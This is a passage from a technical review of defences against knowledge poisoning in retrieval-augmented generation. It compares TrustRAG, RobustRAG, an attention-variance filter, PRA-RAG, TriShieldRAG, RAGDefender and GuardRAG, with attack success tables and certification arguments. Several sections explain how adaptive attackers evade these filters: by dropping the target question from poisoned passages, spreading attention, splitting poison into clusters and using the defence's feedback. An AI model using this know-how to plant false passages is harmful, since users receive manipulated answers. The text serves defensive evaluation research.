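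| Attack, with one passage per question | ASR with no defence | ASR with TrustRAG | ASR with RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 53% | 50% | 19% |
| AuthChain (the attack by Chang and colleagues) | 67% | 44% | 19% |
| PIA-direct | 74% | 64% | 19% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 74% | 61% | 20% |
| DenialRAG | 76% | 44% | 18% |

TrustRAG hardly affected PoisonedRAG, and every other attack still succeeded at least 44% of the time. This fits the example, in which clustering cannot detect the poison when there is only one poisoned passage. The larger reductions for AuthChain and DenialRAG probably came from TrustRAG's second stage, but the test did not measure the stages separately.

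The PoisonedRAG result conflicts with what Zhou and colleagues reported. They found that TrustRAG reduced the ASR on HotpotQA from 68% to 13% with Mistral-Nemo. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that the ASR fell only from 73% to 70% with Mistral-7B. The 70% figure is closer to what Zhou and colleagues measured with clustering alone, so TrustRAG's second stage may have worked differently in Zhurekbay and colleagues' implementation. Mistral-7B, the smaller model, might also have known fewer of the answers, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the ASR was still 60% with the much newer GPT-5.2.

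RobustRAG did much better than TrustRAG against all five attacks, but TrustRAG did better in RSB, where each question had five PoisonedRAG passages. The number of poisoned passages probably explains much of this reversal. RobustRAG combines separate results, and a single poisoned passage can influence only one of them. Five similar passages can influence most of the results, but TrustRAG can easily recognise such passages as a group.

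RobustRAG's protection reduced accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' tests. With Mistral-Nemo and no attack, RobustRAG answered 54% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 78% for the undefended system and 57% for the model with no documents.

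## Can a few poisoned passages control an answer without leaving a trace?

A few poisoned passages that control an answer usually leave a trace, at least in the attacks researchers have tested so far. When one passage in ten overrides the other nine, the generator tends to give it an unusually large share of its attention while writing the answer. A filter can measure this even if the passage is fluent, relevant to the question and unlike the others. The trace weakens if the attacker plants more passages or writes them to evade the filter, or if few genuine passages contain the correct answer. Other defences limit how much any one passage can affect the answer, without looking for a trace.

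### Why a minority should stand out

Choudhary and colleagues base their defence on how much each passage influences the answer. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", of which nine name Sam Altman and one names Tim Cook. If every passage had equal influence, the generator would answer Sam Altman. For it to answer Tim Cook, the poisoned passage must outweigh the other nine combined. Influence should be much more even in a clean retrieval where the passages agree, so a defender who could measure influence could detect the attack without knowing which answer is true.

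The argument is weaker when most of the passages don't address the question. If only one passage names Altman, the poisoned passage has to outweigh just that one. A clean retrieval might also look just as lopsided, because the only passage that answers the question would dominate it.

### A game that measures stealth

To define stealth precisely, Choudhary and colleagues use a game with an arbiter, an attacker and a defender:

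1. The arbiter picks a question and a false target answer, and retrieves the top-k passages from the clean collection.
2. The attacker, who knows the whole system and collection, writes at most εk poisoned passages. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is one passage.
3. The arbiter adds the poisoned passages to the collection and retrieves again.
4. The arbiter gives the defender the question and both sets of passages in random order. The defender cannot see the collection.
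5. The defender guesses which set is poisoned.

The defender's advantage is the distance between the probability of winning and a coin toss:

Adv = |P(defender wins) − ½|

A defender's advantage ranges from 0 for random guessing to 0.5 for always being right. An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power has an advantage greater than τ, and perfectly stealthy if τ is 0.

Choudhary and colleagues built a defender that won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.78 − 0.5 = 0.28. They counted only attacks that had fooled the undefended system.

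The win rate resembles an AUROC, since both give the probability that a poisoned item looks more suspicious than a clean one. But the game always compares two retrievals for the same question. An operator has the harder task of deciding whether a single retrieval looks suspicious.

The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. The win rate averaged about 84% on both versions of RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about recent news, but 68% on Natural Questions. In one Natural Questions test it was 41%, worse than chance. The formula converts this to an advantage of 0.09, but a defender could use it only if they knew in advance to reverse every guess.

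### From attention weights to a filter

Whenever a language model produces a new token, it assigns each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much information it draws from that token. A model has many sets of these weights. Choudhary and colleagues average them into one table, in which A[i, j] is the attention from the i-th answer token to the j-th input token.

A passage's score adds up the attention that its most-attended tokens receive over the whole answer:

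Score(z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ A[i, j]

Here i runs over the tokens of the answer and j over the α most-attended tokens in passage z. Choudhary and colleagues tried α = 5, α = 10 and all tokens. They then converted each passage's score to a percentage of the total for all retrieved passages.

Suppose ten clean passages score 14, 12, 11, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8 and 7. The mean is 10 and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 3.6. If a poisoned passage replaces one of them and scores 37, and the other nine now score 7 each, the mean is still 10 but the variance is (27² + 9 × 3²)/10 = 81.

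The Attention-Variance Filter compares the variance with a threshold, which is 26.2 in the main tests. It removes nothing from the clean set, whose variance of 3.6 is below the threshold. In the poisoned set, it removes the passage that scored 37. It then recalculates the scores and repeats until the variance is low enough or it has removed a fraction ε of the passages. With ε = 0.1, it can remove only one passage out of ten, so the operator has to decide in advance how many poisoned passages to expect.

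Models also tend to give slightly more attention to text near the end of the input. To reduce this effect, the filter first sorts the passages by their attention scores.

Choudhary and colleagues used RealtimeQA and Llama 2 to set the threshold at one standard deviation above the mean variance of clean retrievals. They used the same value for every other model and benchmark.

### Tests with one poisoned passage in ten

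The tests covered four benchmarks and five models: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B, a small DeepSeek-R1 model and GPT-4o. Each benchmark supplied 100 questions, and each attack planted one passage among ten retrieved ones. The main tests used PoisonedRAG, in which the passage gives a false account of the facts, and a prompt injection attack, in which the passage tells the model to give the target answer.

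Without a defence, the highest attack success rate (ASR) in the main tests was 88.2%, for prompt injection against Llama 2 on RealtimeQA. Choudhary and colleagues report that the filter reduced the average ASR to between 4.8% and 6.6%, depending on the benchmark.

Those averages use whichever value of α gave the lowest ASR for each combination of model, attack and benchmark, but an operator would have to choose one value before seeing an attack. The table gives averages for two fixed values of α, calculated from the published results. The last two rows use Wikipedia instead of Google Search and cover only three of the models.

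| Benchmark and source | No defence | Filter, five tokens per passage | Filter, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA multiple-choice, Google | 24% | 9% | 8% |
| RealtimeQA, Google | 33% | 9% | 7% |
| Natural Questions, Google | 22% | 7% | 7% |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 73% | 12% | 21% |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 57% | 10% | 24% |

The filter helps in every row, but more attacks still succeed on Wikipedia. Counting only five tokens per passage protected better there but reduced accuracy when there was no attack, from an average of 51% to 42% on Natural Questions. The threshold may be partly responsible, because Choudhary and colleagues calculated it from scores that included all tokens.

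The undefended figures also depend on the set-up. PoisonedRAG fooled Mistral-7B on 23% of RealtimeQA questions in this test, but on 80% in a similar test in the RobustRAG paper. Both tests poisoned one passage in ten. Differences in the position or wording of those passages may explain the gap.

The filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of the attacks that had fooled two of the undefended models. It did worst against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, where it missed the passage about a third of the time.

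GPT-4o does not expose its attention weights, so Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B to score and filter the passages, then passed the rest to GPT-4o. On RealtimeQA with all tokens counted, this cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 27% to 9%. Operators of closed models can therefore use the filter, although it measures the passages' influence on a different model from the one that writes the answer.

### The developers' own attempt to evade the filter

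Choudhary and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. They searched for versions of each poisoned passage that still produced the target answer but spread the generator's attention more evenly. The attack success rate ranged from 10% to 35% and averaged 22%.

Each result comes from only 20 questions, so the highest, 35%, represents seven successes, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 57%. The team also favoured questions on which existing attacks had already fooled the undefended system. The 35% is therefore closer to a bypass rate than to an ASR for questions in general, and comparing it with the undefended figures in the table would understate the filter's effectiveness.

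On the other hand, the search was limited to 100 steps. A more efficient method or a longer search might succeed more often, so the results don't show the most an informed attacker could achieve.

Choudhary and colleagues consider the attack impractical because it needs access to the model and the exact clean passages retrieved, and because it takes an average of about 1.7 to 5.2 hours per question. Attacking thousands of questions would therefore take a lot of computing time, but an attacker who cared about one valuable question could easily wait five hours. The need to know the clean passages is probably a greater obstacle, especially if the collection changes often.

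A newer attack, *InceptionRAG*, reached a 72% attack success rate against this filter on Natural Questions with two planted passages in ten, compared with at most 17% for older attacks.

### When the assumptions fail

The argument assumes that poisoned passages are a minority. As their number grows, they can share the attention among themselves, so that none of them stands out. If m of ten passages are poisoned, each receives a share of a per cent, and the clean passages split the rest equally, the variance is

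Var = (a − 10)² · m/(10 − m)

Setting this equal to 26.2 gives the largest share that the poisoned passages can receive before the filter acts.

| Poisoned passages out of ten | Attention they can receive in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 5 | 76% |

With five poisoned passages, three-quarters of the generator's attention could go to poisoned text without triggering the filter. Real attention is unlikely to split this evenly, but the filter did become less effective as the fraction of poisoned passages rose. When four of ten passages were poisoned, PoisonedRAG's average ASR on multiple-choice RealtimeQA was 33%, even though the filter could remove up to four passages.

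Choudhary and colleagues also assume that the clean passages agree and that at least two contain the correct answer. If only one does, the filter may mistake it for poison and remove it. With all tokens counted, the filter removed a passage in 36% of clean retrievals on Natural Questions, compared with 9–11% on multiple-choice RealtimeQA. Zhang and colleagues found in their benchmark that most Natural Questions searches returned only one correct passage in the top five, which may explain the difference.

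These false-positive rates are percentages of retrievals, not passages. Removing one of ten passages from 36% of retrievals removes only 3.6% of clean passages. But these are the passages the generator relied on most, so losing them could matter more than the percentage suggests.

A further assumption is that attention reflects influence. Choudhary and colleagues describe attention weights as a proxy that takes little compute and works on existing attacks, but they don't claim that the weights show what caused an answer. In their adaptive attack, some passages still controlled the answer after their attention scores had become less unusual, so a passage's influence doesn't always match its attention score.

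Passage length may also explain some of the filter's success. The PoisonedRAG passages in the main tests averaged about 390 characters, compared with about 190 for clean ones, partly because the team included each false story twice to strengthen the attack. Longer passages have more tokens to attract attention. When the score counted all tokens, the defender won the game against PoisonedRAG 82% of the time on average. When it counted only five tokens per passage, which largely removes the advantage of length, the win rate fell to 67%.

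Passage length can't fully explain the defender's results. The prompt injection passages were no longer than the clean ones on RealtimeQA and shorter on Natural Questions, yet the defender's win rate against them was 86% with five tokens and 81% with all tokens. A more direct test of influence would remove each passage in turn and check whether the answer changed, but it would require running the generator ten more times for every question.

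Even if a successful attack always leaves some trace, finding it may take too much computation to be practical. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could make the trace that hard to find.

### Limiting influence instead of detecting it

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that doesn't need to identify the poisoned passage. The generator answers the question from each passage separately, and a second step combines the answers. If one of ten passages is poisoned, it can completely control the answer generated from it but can't affect how the generator reads the other nine.

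Some defences make it possible to prove that certain attacks will fail. A certificate for a question guarantees that the system will answer correctly whatever an attacker writes, provided the attacker controls no more than a stated number of the retrieved passages. The guarantee covers attackers who know everything about the defence, so it doesn't depend on the tester having found the best attack.

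The proof is easiest to follow when the system chooses from a fixed list of answers by majority vote. Suppose the ten clean passages, from highest-ranked to lowest, produce these votes: Altman, Altman, Cook, Altman, no answer, Altman, Cook, Altman, no answer, Altman. The two votes for Cook are mistakes, perhaps caused by articles that mention both companies.

Each poisoned passage that enters the top ten pushes out the lowest-ranked clean one. In the worst case, every poisoned passage votes for Cook.

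| Poisoned passages | Clean votes left for Altman | Clean votes left for Cook | Worst final vote | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 to 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 to 5 | No |

The answer is certain if its lead among the clean votes is larger than the number of poisoned passages. If all ten clean passages had voted for Altman, the certificate would cover up to four poisoned passages, because five could produce a tie.

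### Combining answers in free text

Most systems don't have a fixed list of answers, so a simple vote would treat "Sam Altman" and "The CEO is Altman" as different. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards rare keywords and has the generator answer the question again using only the rest. Repeating a keyword within one answer doesn't increase its count, so a poisoned passage can add at most one to each keyword's count.

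In the main question-answering tests, a keyword was kept if it appeared in at least 20% of the answers, not counting passages for which the generator replied "I don't know". Suppose eight of ten passages produce an answer and one of the eight is poisoned. The cut-off is 1.6, so a keyword needs to appear in two answers. "Altman" appears in five, so it is kept whatever the attacker does, while "Cook" appears only in the poisoned answer and is dropped. If one clean answer mentions "Brockman", the attacker can decide whether that keyword is kept by repeating it or leaving it out. To certify the question, Xiang and colleagues run the final step with every combination of keywords that the attacker could produce and check that the answer is correct each time.

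The rule gives less protection when few passages answer the question. If only five produce an answer, the cut-off is one, and a keyword from a single poisoned passage survives. This is especially likely for HotpotQA questions, which need facts from several passages. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, the keyword version of RobustRAG had an ASR of 16% to 25% on HotpotQA when one passage in ten was poisoned.

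Another version of RobustRAG, which works better for long answers, has the generator calculate the probability of each possible next token from each passage separately, then adds up the probabilities for each token. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the clean passages give "Sam" a total of 6.2 and "Tim" 1.5, a single poisoned passage cannot reverse the order.

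### How many questions could be certified

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per question-answering benchmark, with one poisoned passage among ten. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B, with majority voting for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the others. The last column shows accuracy during an actual PoisonedRAG attack. They did not report this for the multiple-choice questions.

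| Benchmark | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA multiple-choice | 81% | 71% | Not reported |
| RealtimeQA | 71% | 38% | 72% |
| Natural Questions | 61% | 26% | 64% |

During the attack, the system correctly answered many questions that Xiang and colleagues couldn't certify. Some of these answers might fail against a better attack. Others may be safe even though they can't be proved safe with this method, since a question also fails certification when there are too many keyword combinations to check. Accuracy against the strongest possible attack probably lies between the last two columns.

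Choudhary and colleagues compared their filter with the keyword version of RobustRAG in 30 combinations of model, attack and benchmark. RobustRAG had the lower attack success rate in 23, but it answered fewer questions correctly under attack in 17. Together, the two defences reduced the average attack success rate to 1.2%. However, RobustRAG's certificate wouldn't automatically apply to the combined system, because an attacker might cause the filter to remove a clean passage whose vote the certificate relies on.

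### What a certificate doesn't cover

A certificate for one poisoned passage gives no guarantee against two. It also doesn't limit how many poisoned passages the retriever returns, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can fill the top ten. No useful certificate is possible in the standard PoisonedRAG test, where five planted passages fill nearly all of the top five.

An operator also can't issue a certificate when a user asks a new question, because certification requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. It can therefore only measure performance on a benchmark. A certified accuracy of 38% means that 38 of the 100 test questions had a guarantee for that model and those retrieved passages. The proportion may differ for an operator's own documents and users.

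Xiang and colleagues judged correctness by string matching, so a response that named Sam Altman could count as correct even if it also presented Tim Cook as a serious possibility. A certificate also doesn't ensure that the clean sources are accurate. If most of them make the same mistake, the system will reliably repeat it.

### PRA-RAG: limiting the change in meaning

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer defence with a different kind of guarantee. It combines passages before the generator answers, instead of generating a separate answer from each one. In the paper's tests, this took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG.

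PRA-RAG retrieves eight passages by default and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins the embeddings of the passages in each group, then measures the distance from each group needed to include more than half of all the groups. It selects the group with the smallest such distance, averages the embeddings of its three passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the result to the generator.

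If one of the eight passages is poisoned, 35 of the 56 groups contain only clean text. That is a majority, so a poisoned group can't have the support of more than half of the groups unless it is close to some clean ones. With two poisoned passages, only 20 groups are clean and the guarantee no longer applies. Tan and colleagues describe their main tests as having 20% poison, but 20% of eight is 1.6, which they round down to one passage.

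The defence also kept the ASR at or below 3% in a test outside its guarantee, where four of 20 passages were poisoned and fewer than half of the groups were clean. In the main tests with Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 46% to 1% on Natural Questions and from 48% to 3% on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, though, it answered only 37% of questions correctly under attack, compared with 56% for RobustRAG, which had an ASR of 24%.

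PRA-RAG's guarantee concerns the combined embedding. Tan and colleagues calculate the largest angle by which poison could move it:

d ≤ 3R̂

Here R̂ is a distance large enough to include a majority of the groups even after allowing for the poisoned ones. On Natural Questions, the average bound under PoisonedRAG ranged from 0.93 to 1.74 radians (53° to 100°), depending on the model. Two embeddings 90° apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so a bound this loose allows the meaning of the combined text to change almost completely.

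The proof also relies on a stronger assumption than the main text suggests. Tan and colleagues write there that clean and poisoned passages need not be clearly separated, but in the appendix they assume a gap between clean and poisoned groups. They acknowledge that without this gap, no method of this kind can guarantee choosing a clean group. A fluent false passage on the same subject as the genuine ones might leave little or no gap.

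Smaller bounds don't correspond to greater robustness when comparing models, although Tan and colleagues present them as a sign of it. On Natural Questions, Vicuna-7B had the highest bound, 1.74, and an attack success rate of 1%, while GPT-5-mini had the lowest, 0.93, and a rate of 4%. Even a much tighter bound on the angle wouldn't guarantee the correct answer, because changing "Sam Altman" to "Tim Cook" may move an embedding only slightly.

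## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

An attacker who knows how a defence works can often evade it, sometimes completely. The clearest RAG example is a three-layer defence that cut the attack success rate (ASR) of PoisonedRAG from 79% to 1%, but gave no measurable protection once the attacker avoided a single surface pattern. Two other defences held up much better when their own developers attacked them, although the developers left a lot untried.

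### Why security researchers want adaptive tests

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret keys, a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. The assumption is realistic for RAG, because researchers often publish their defences with code and default thresholds. An adaptive test therefore lets the attacker design the attack around the defence.

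The case for adaptive tests comes mostly from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs (usually images) with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) recounts how defences in that field kept failing. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples by optimising against the statistic each method measured. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that one conference had accepted, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made the model's gradients useless to standard attacks, which used them to work out how to change an image. The model's underlying mistakes remained, and attacks tailored to each defence could still find them. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences and advised testers to let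 the attacker change strategy in response to the defence.

Defences for language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its developer's rules). Their attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

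### How TriShieldRAG works

Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG so that a passage that gets past one check would still have to pass two more. Its three layers are a screen for individual passages, a trust score and a panel of models.

The screen checks passages for repetitive wording and for surface patterns, such as the target question repeated word for word. It blocks any passage that scores 0.5 or more. The design also includes a check for unusual embeddings, but that check was inactive in the tests.

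The system then gives each remaining passage a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance is 1 for a trusted source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one marked untrusted. Consistency is the share of the passage's words that also occur in the other retrieved passages, and relevance is the retriever's score. The system removes passages with a trust score below 0.35.

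Finally, three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) read the same passages and answer the question. If at least two agree, the system gives their answer. Otherwise it drops the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and holds one more vote. In the worst case, a question takes six model calls instead of one.

### From 1% to 62%

Mohanty and colleagues used the full Natural Questions collection and the original PoisonedRAG passages, five for each of 100 target questions. They also ran the test on HotpotQA. The table gives the average ASR over three or four runs.

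| Benchmark | Poisoned passages | ASR with no defence | ASR with TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted to avoid the screen | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted to avoid the screen | 86% | 85% |

The screen produced almost all of the improvement in the static test on Natural Questions. Every original passage scored exactly 0.5, because it contained the target question and triggered no other pattern. If the screen had blocked only passages scoring above 0.5, it would have let all of them through.

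The adaptive attacker removed that pattern but kept PoisonedRAG's false stories unchanged. This required no optimisation, queries to the system or access to the retriever. The 500 passages now scored between 0.10 and 0.31, and the screen blocked none of them. It also missed every adapted passage on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, but Mohanty and colleagues did not measure the ASR on MS MARCO.

Mohanty and colleagues intend their screen to run at ingestion, where even the static result may be too optimistic. One of the screen's checks compares the passage with the target question, which an operator usually doesn't know until a user asks it. The check makes more sense after retrieval, when the question is known.

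On Natural Questions, avoiding the screen weakened the attack. The ASR without a defence fell from 79% to 56%, probably because the passages matched the question less closely and the retriever returned fewer of them. Zou and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested their false stories without the question. The right baseline for TriShieldRAG's 62% is therefore 56%, not 79%.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the defence is harmful on Natural Questions, but the evidence is weak. All the runs used the same 100 questions, so the six-point gap could reflect the choice of questions, and the gap did not appear on HotpotQA. The safer conclusion is that the trust score and the panel gave little or no protection on either benchmark.

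### Why the other two layers failed together

The trust score and the panel both rely on the retrieved passages as a group, so enough poisoned passages in the group can make both wrong.

Mohanty and colleagues expected consistency to favour genuine passages as long as these were in the majority, that is, up to a poison fraction of 0.5. In their measurements, it started to favour poison at 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS MARCO. When they split the Natural Questions targets in half, the limits were 0.209 and 0.219, so the low figure there does not seem to be due to the choice of questions.

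The formula suggests why a minority of poisoned passages can be enough. A word raises a passage's score if it occurs in any of the other passages, so a passage needs only one similar passage to score well. If two poisoned passages share 80% of their words, each has a consistency of at least 0.8. Genuine passages from Natural Questions averaged 0.563 when no poisoned passages were present.

Mohanty and colleagues measured the three limits on sets of five passages, so the exact values must be interpolations. Consistency begins to favour the poison when two of the five passages are poisoned on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and when three are poisoned on MS MARCO. The researchers attribute the higher limit on MS MARCO to its short web extracts, which share a lot of boilerplate and so are also consistent with one another. They had tried to predict the limits from how much vocabulary the passages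 share, but the prediction for MS MARCO was below 0.214, and they abandoned the formula. An operator would therefore have to measure the limit for each collection, and a different attack could change it.

The panel has a similar weakness. Suppose poison fools each of three models 20% of the time. The majority is wrong on only about 10% of questions if the models' errors are independent, but on 20%, the same as a single model, if the same passages fool all three. When each model is fooled more than half the time, voting increases the error rate even if the errors are independent. At 60% each, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

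Mohanty and colleagues measured the effect of the poison fraction directly by assembling sets of five passages for the 100 Natural Questions targets. They used the adapted poisoned passages, so only the trust score and the panel could stop them.

| Poisoned passages out of five | ASR | Average agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
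| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

Agreement was highest, at 0.96, when all five passages were poisoned and the ASR reached 99%. It was almost as high when there was no poison and the ASR was 2%, which counts against Mohanty and colleagues' description of agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. Agreement was high when the passages supported one answer, true or false, and lower when they conflicted. It therefore indicates that the evidence is consistent, not that the answer is right. For the votes to be more independent, they would have to come from different passages, as they do in RobustRAG, which Mohanty and colleagues now consider the better design.

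They did not report undefended results for these sets, so it is unclear how much of the low ASR with one poisoned passage came from the defence and how much from the models' own ability to resist a single false passage.

Their explanation of the extra six points on Natural Questions also fits poorly with their data. They argue that poisoned passages had higher trust scores than genuine ones, so the system discarded the genuine passages when the models disagreed. But in the assembled sets, the system never discarded a genuine passage when three or more of the five passages were poisoned. It discarded genuine passages most often when there was no poison, on 11 questions out of 100. Even with four poisoned passages, the most trusted passage was genuine on 68% of questions.

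The trust score did this well partly because the planted passages were labelled as poisoned. The label lowered their provenance to 0.1 and gave genuine passages from unknown sources an advantage of 0.18. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since an operator who could label poisoned passages correctly would not need the defence. TriShieldRAG might have done even worse if the poisoned passages had been unlabelled.

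A simpler explanation for the six points is that TriShieldRAG's panel of three models may have been easier to fool than the single model in the undefended system. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

### Attacks on RAGDefender and GuardRAG

RAGDefender and GuardRAG both look for groups of similar passages, so an informed attacker would try to make the poisoned passages less alike. Kim and colleagues tried this against RAGDefender on MS MARCO, with twice as many poisoned passages as clean ones. The ASR was 97% without the defence and 15% with it. Other variations, such as changing the vocabulary or sentence structure, reached between 5% and 13%. Knowing the defence therefore helped the attacker only a little, since the ASR in the static test with the same proportion of poison was between 4% and 10%,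 depending on the model.

Kim and colleagues also tested an attacker who planted several groups of passages, each supporting a different false answer. On Natural Questions, with ten poisoned passages for every clean one, RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 18%.

These attackers were probably far from the strongest possible. A strategy that mixed several kinds of change reached only 13%, less than making the passages less similar did on its own, which suggests that nobody had tuned the mixed strategy to RAGDefender. Poisoned passages were also the majority in these tests, so RAGDefender always had a large group to find. An attacker who knew the defence fully could also vary the number of poisoned passages, which RAGDefender has to estimate before it removes any. Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

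Jiao and colleagues ran two adaptive tests of GuardRAG on HotpotQA. In one, the attacker wrote five passages in two groups with different meanings to make them less likely to form a single cluster. The ASR was 76% without GuardRAG and 6% with it, and GuardRAG removed 99% of the poisoned passages.

The attack in this test almost always failed to split the poisoned passages into separate clusters, so the result doesn't show how GuardRAG would perform against an attacker who succeeded. GuardRAG removes only one cluster per question, plus near-duplicates. If the retriever returned all five passages and the groups of three and two had formed separate clusters, at least one poisoned passage would have survived, and GuardRAG could have removed at most 80% of the poison. The two groups must therefore have ended up in the same cluster almost every time.

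The other test gave the attacker much more help. The attacker wrote 15 candidate passages for each question and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that clustered less tightly but would still be retrieved. These passages had an ASR of 23% against GuardRAG, compared with 6% for the ordinary PoisonedRAG passages. Without GuardRAG, both sets had an ASR of 77%. GuardRAG removed only 72% of the poison, and 64% of the answers were correct.

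This attacker had extensive access but made only a limited search. It chose five passages from 15, which allows only 3,003 combinations, and its search method, beam search, normally examines only the most promising ones. It also selected from existing passages instead of using the feedback to write better ones. A more persistent attacker could probably exceed 23%. The adaptive test of Choudhary and colleagues' attention filter had a similar limit.

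### How to judge an adaptive test

A failed adaptive attack is stronger evidence that a defence works when the attacker is more capable. The table compares the attackers on five criteria.

| Criterion | TriShieldRAG | RAGDefender | GuardRAG, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defence | The pattern that the screen relied on | The use of similarity and shared keywords | The clustering method |
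| Access | Could only plant passages | Could plant passages | Retriever's parameters and feedback from GuardRAG |
| Budget | One simple change, no search | No search budget in the main account | Five passages chosen from 15 |
| Tailored to | The screen only | Similarity and keywords | Clustering |
| Had to be retrieved | Yes, from the full collection | No, the test assumed retrieval | Yes, within the top ten |

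Mohanty and colleagues' attack worked even though their attacker was weak on almost every criterion, which makes the result more worrying. If the attack had failed, that would have been little evidence of what a better one could do.

An attacker may know how a filter works without being able to check whether a draft passes it. But if the code is public, the attacker can run a copy and test drafts privately. A tester who doesn't give the simulated attacker this access should explain what would stop a real attacker from getting it. For example, the operator's exact threshold might be secret, or the attacker might not know which genuine passages the retriever will return.

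The attacker's budget can greatly change the result. Suppose each draft has a 5% chance of evading a filter, independently of the others, and the attacker can check the drafts before planting one. The attacker's chance of success is 5% with one draft, 54% with 15 and over 99% with 100. A test of one attempt is therefore little guide to how a defence will fare against an attacker who can make hundreds. Reporting the ASR at several budgets would show whether it was still rising when the test ended. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure just because an attack takes a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

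A tailored attack targets whatever the defence depends on, which a stronger general-purpose attack may not do. Testers should also check that the evasion works before they measure the ASR. Mohanty and colleagues did this by confirming that every adapted passage passed the screen. A similar check on GuardRAG would have shown that the two groups of passages still formed one cluster. When a defence has several layers, testers should tailor the attack to the whole system. Mohanty and colleagues did not optimise their attack against the trust score or the panel, so a better attack might exceed 62%.

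Finally, the adapted passages still have to be retrieved. Changes that help a passage evade a filter can make it a worse match for the question, as they apparently did on Natural Questions. Kim and colleagues assumed that the retriever would rank every poisoned passage above the clean ones, so their attacker did not face this problem. Jiao and colleagues measured retrieval and found that at least three poisoned passages reached the top ten on 93% of questions in the test with feedback. Testers should also report the undefended ASR for the adapted passages, because otherwise a drop caused by poor retrieval could be credited to the defence.

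### How common adaptive tests are

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of RAG defences published up to July 2026 and rates 48 of them, about two in five, as low concern for how they tested adaptive attacks. The studies cover privacy and copyright as well as poisoning. The share was 51% among the 47 studies that dealt mainly with the integrity or sources of answers, a group that includes defences against poisoning, and about 34% among the rest. Studies with worse ratings may still have included some adaptive testing.

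Few studies let the attacker learn from the system's responses. Only 11 of the 118 allowed several queries with feedback, while 51 allowed a single query and 25 allowed none. This gap matters less for poisoning than for attempts to extract private data, because a poisoned passage can succeed without the attacker querying the system. But a black-box attacker who can query the system can find out which passages are working and replace the others.

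Most of the evidence also comes from people testing their own defences. Of the 118 studies, 108 reported that the defence improved protection, and Liu and colleagues had some concern about the independence of the evaluation in 109. Developers know their systems well enough to attack them effectively, but they have little incentive to keep trying once the results look good. Mohanty and colleagues went further than most by publishing an attack that defeated their own system and correcting their earlier claim about how much poison it could withstand.

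## How much of a detection score comes from how the test poison was written?

In many published tests, a large part of the score may come from how the poison was written. Most teams reuse PoisonedRAG's passages or imitate them, and those passages share features that an attacker could easily change, such as starting with the target question. A detector can score well by recognising only one of these features. TriShieldRAG's screen did this and stopped working once the attacker left the question out. *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, the October 2026 preprint by Kumar and Sahaym, examines how common such features are in tests and how other defences perform when the poison lacks them.

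### Two measures of a poison set

Kumar and Sahaym call these features construction cues, and they measure two of them before running any defence:

containment = (poisoned passages that contain their target question) / (all poisoned passages)

length overlap = (poisoned passages with ℓ₅ ≤ length ≤ ℓ₉₅) / (all poisoned passages)

Containment counts only word-for-word copies of the whole question, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. In the second formula, ℓ₅ and ℓ₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean passages' word counts. If containment is near 1 or length overlap is near 0, a very simple detector might do well.

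| Collection | Containment | Length overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.00 |
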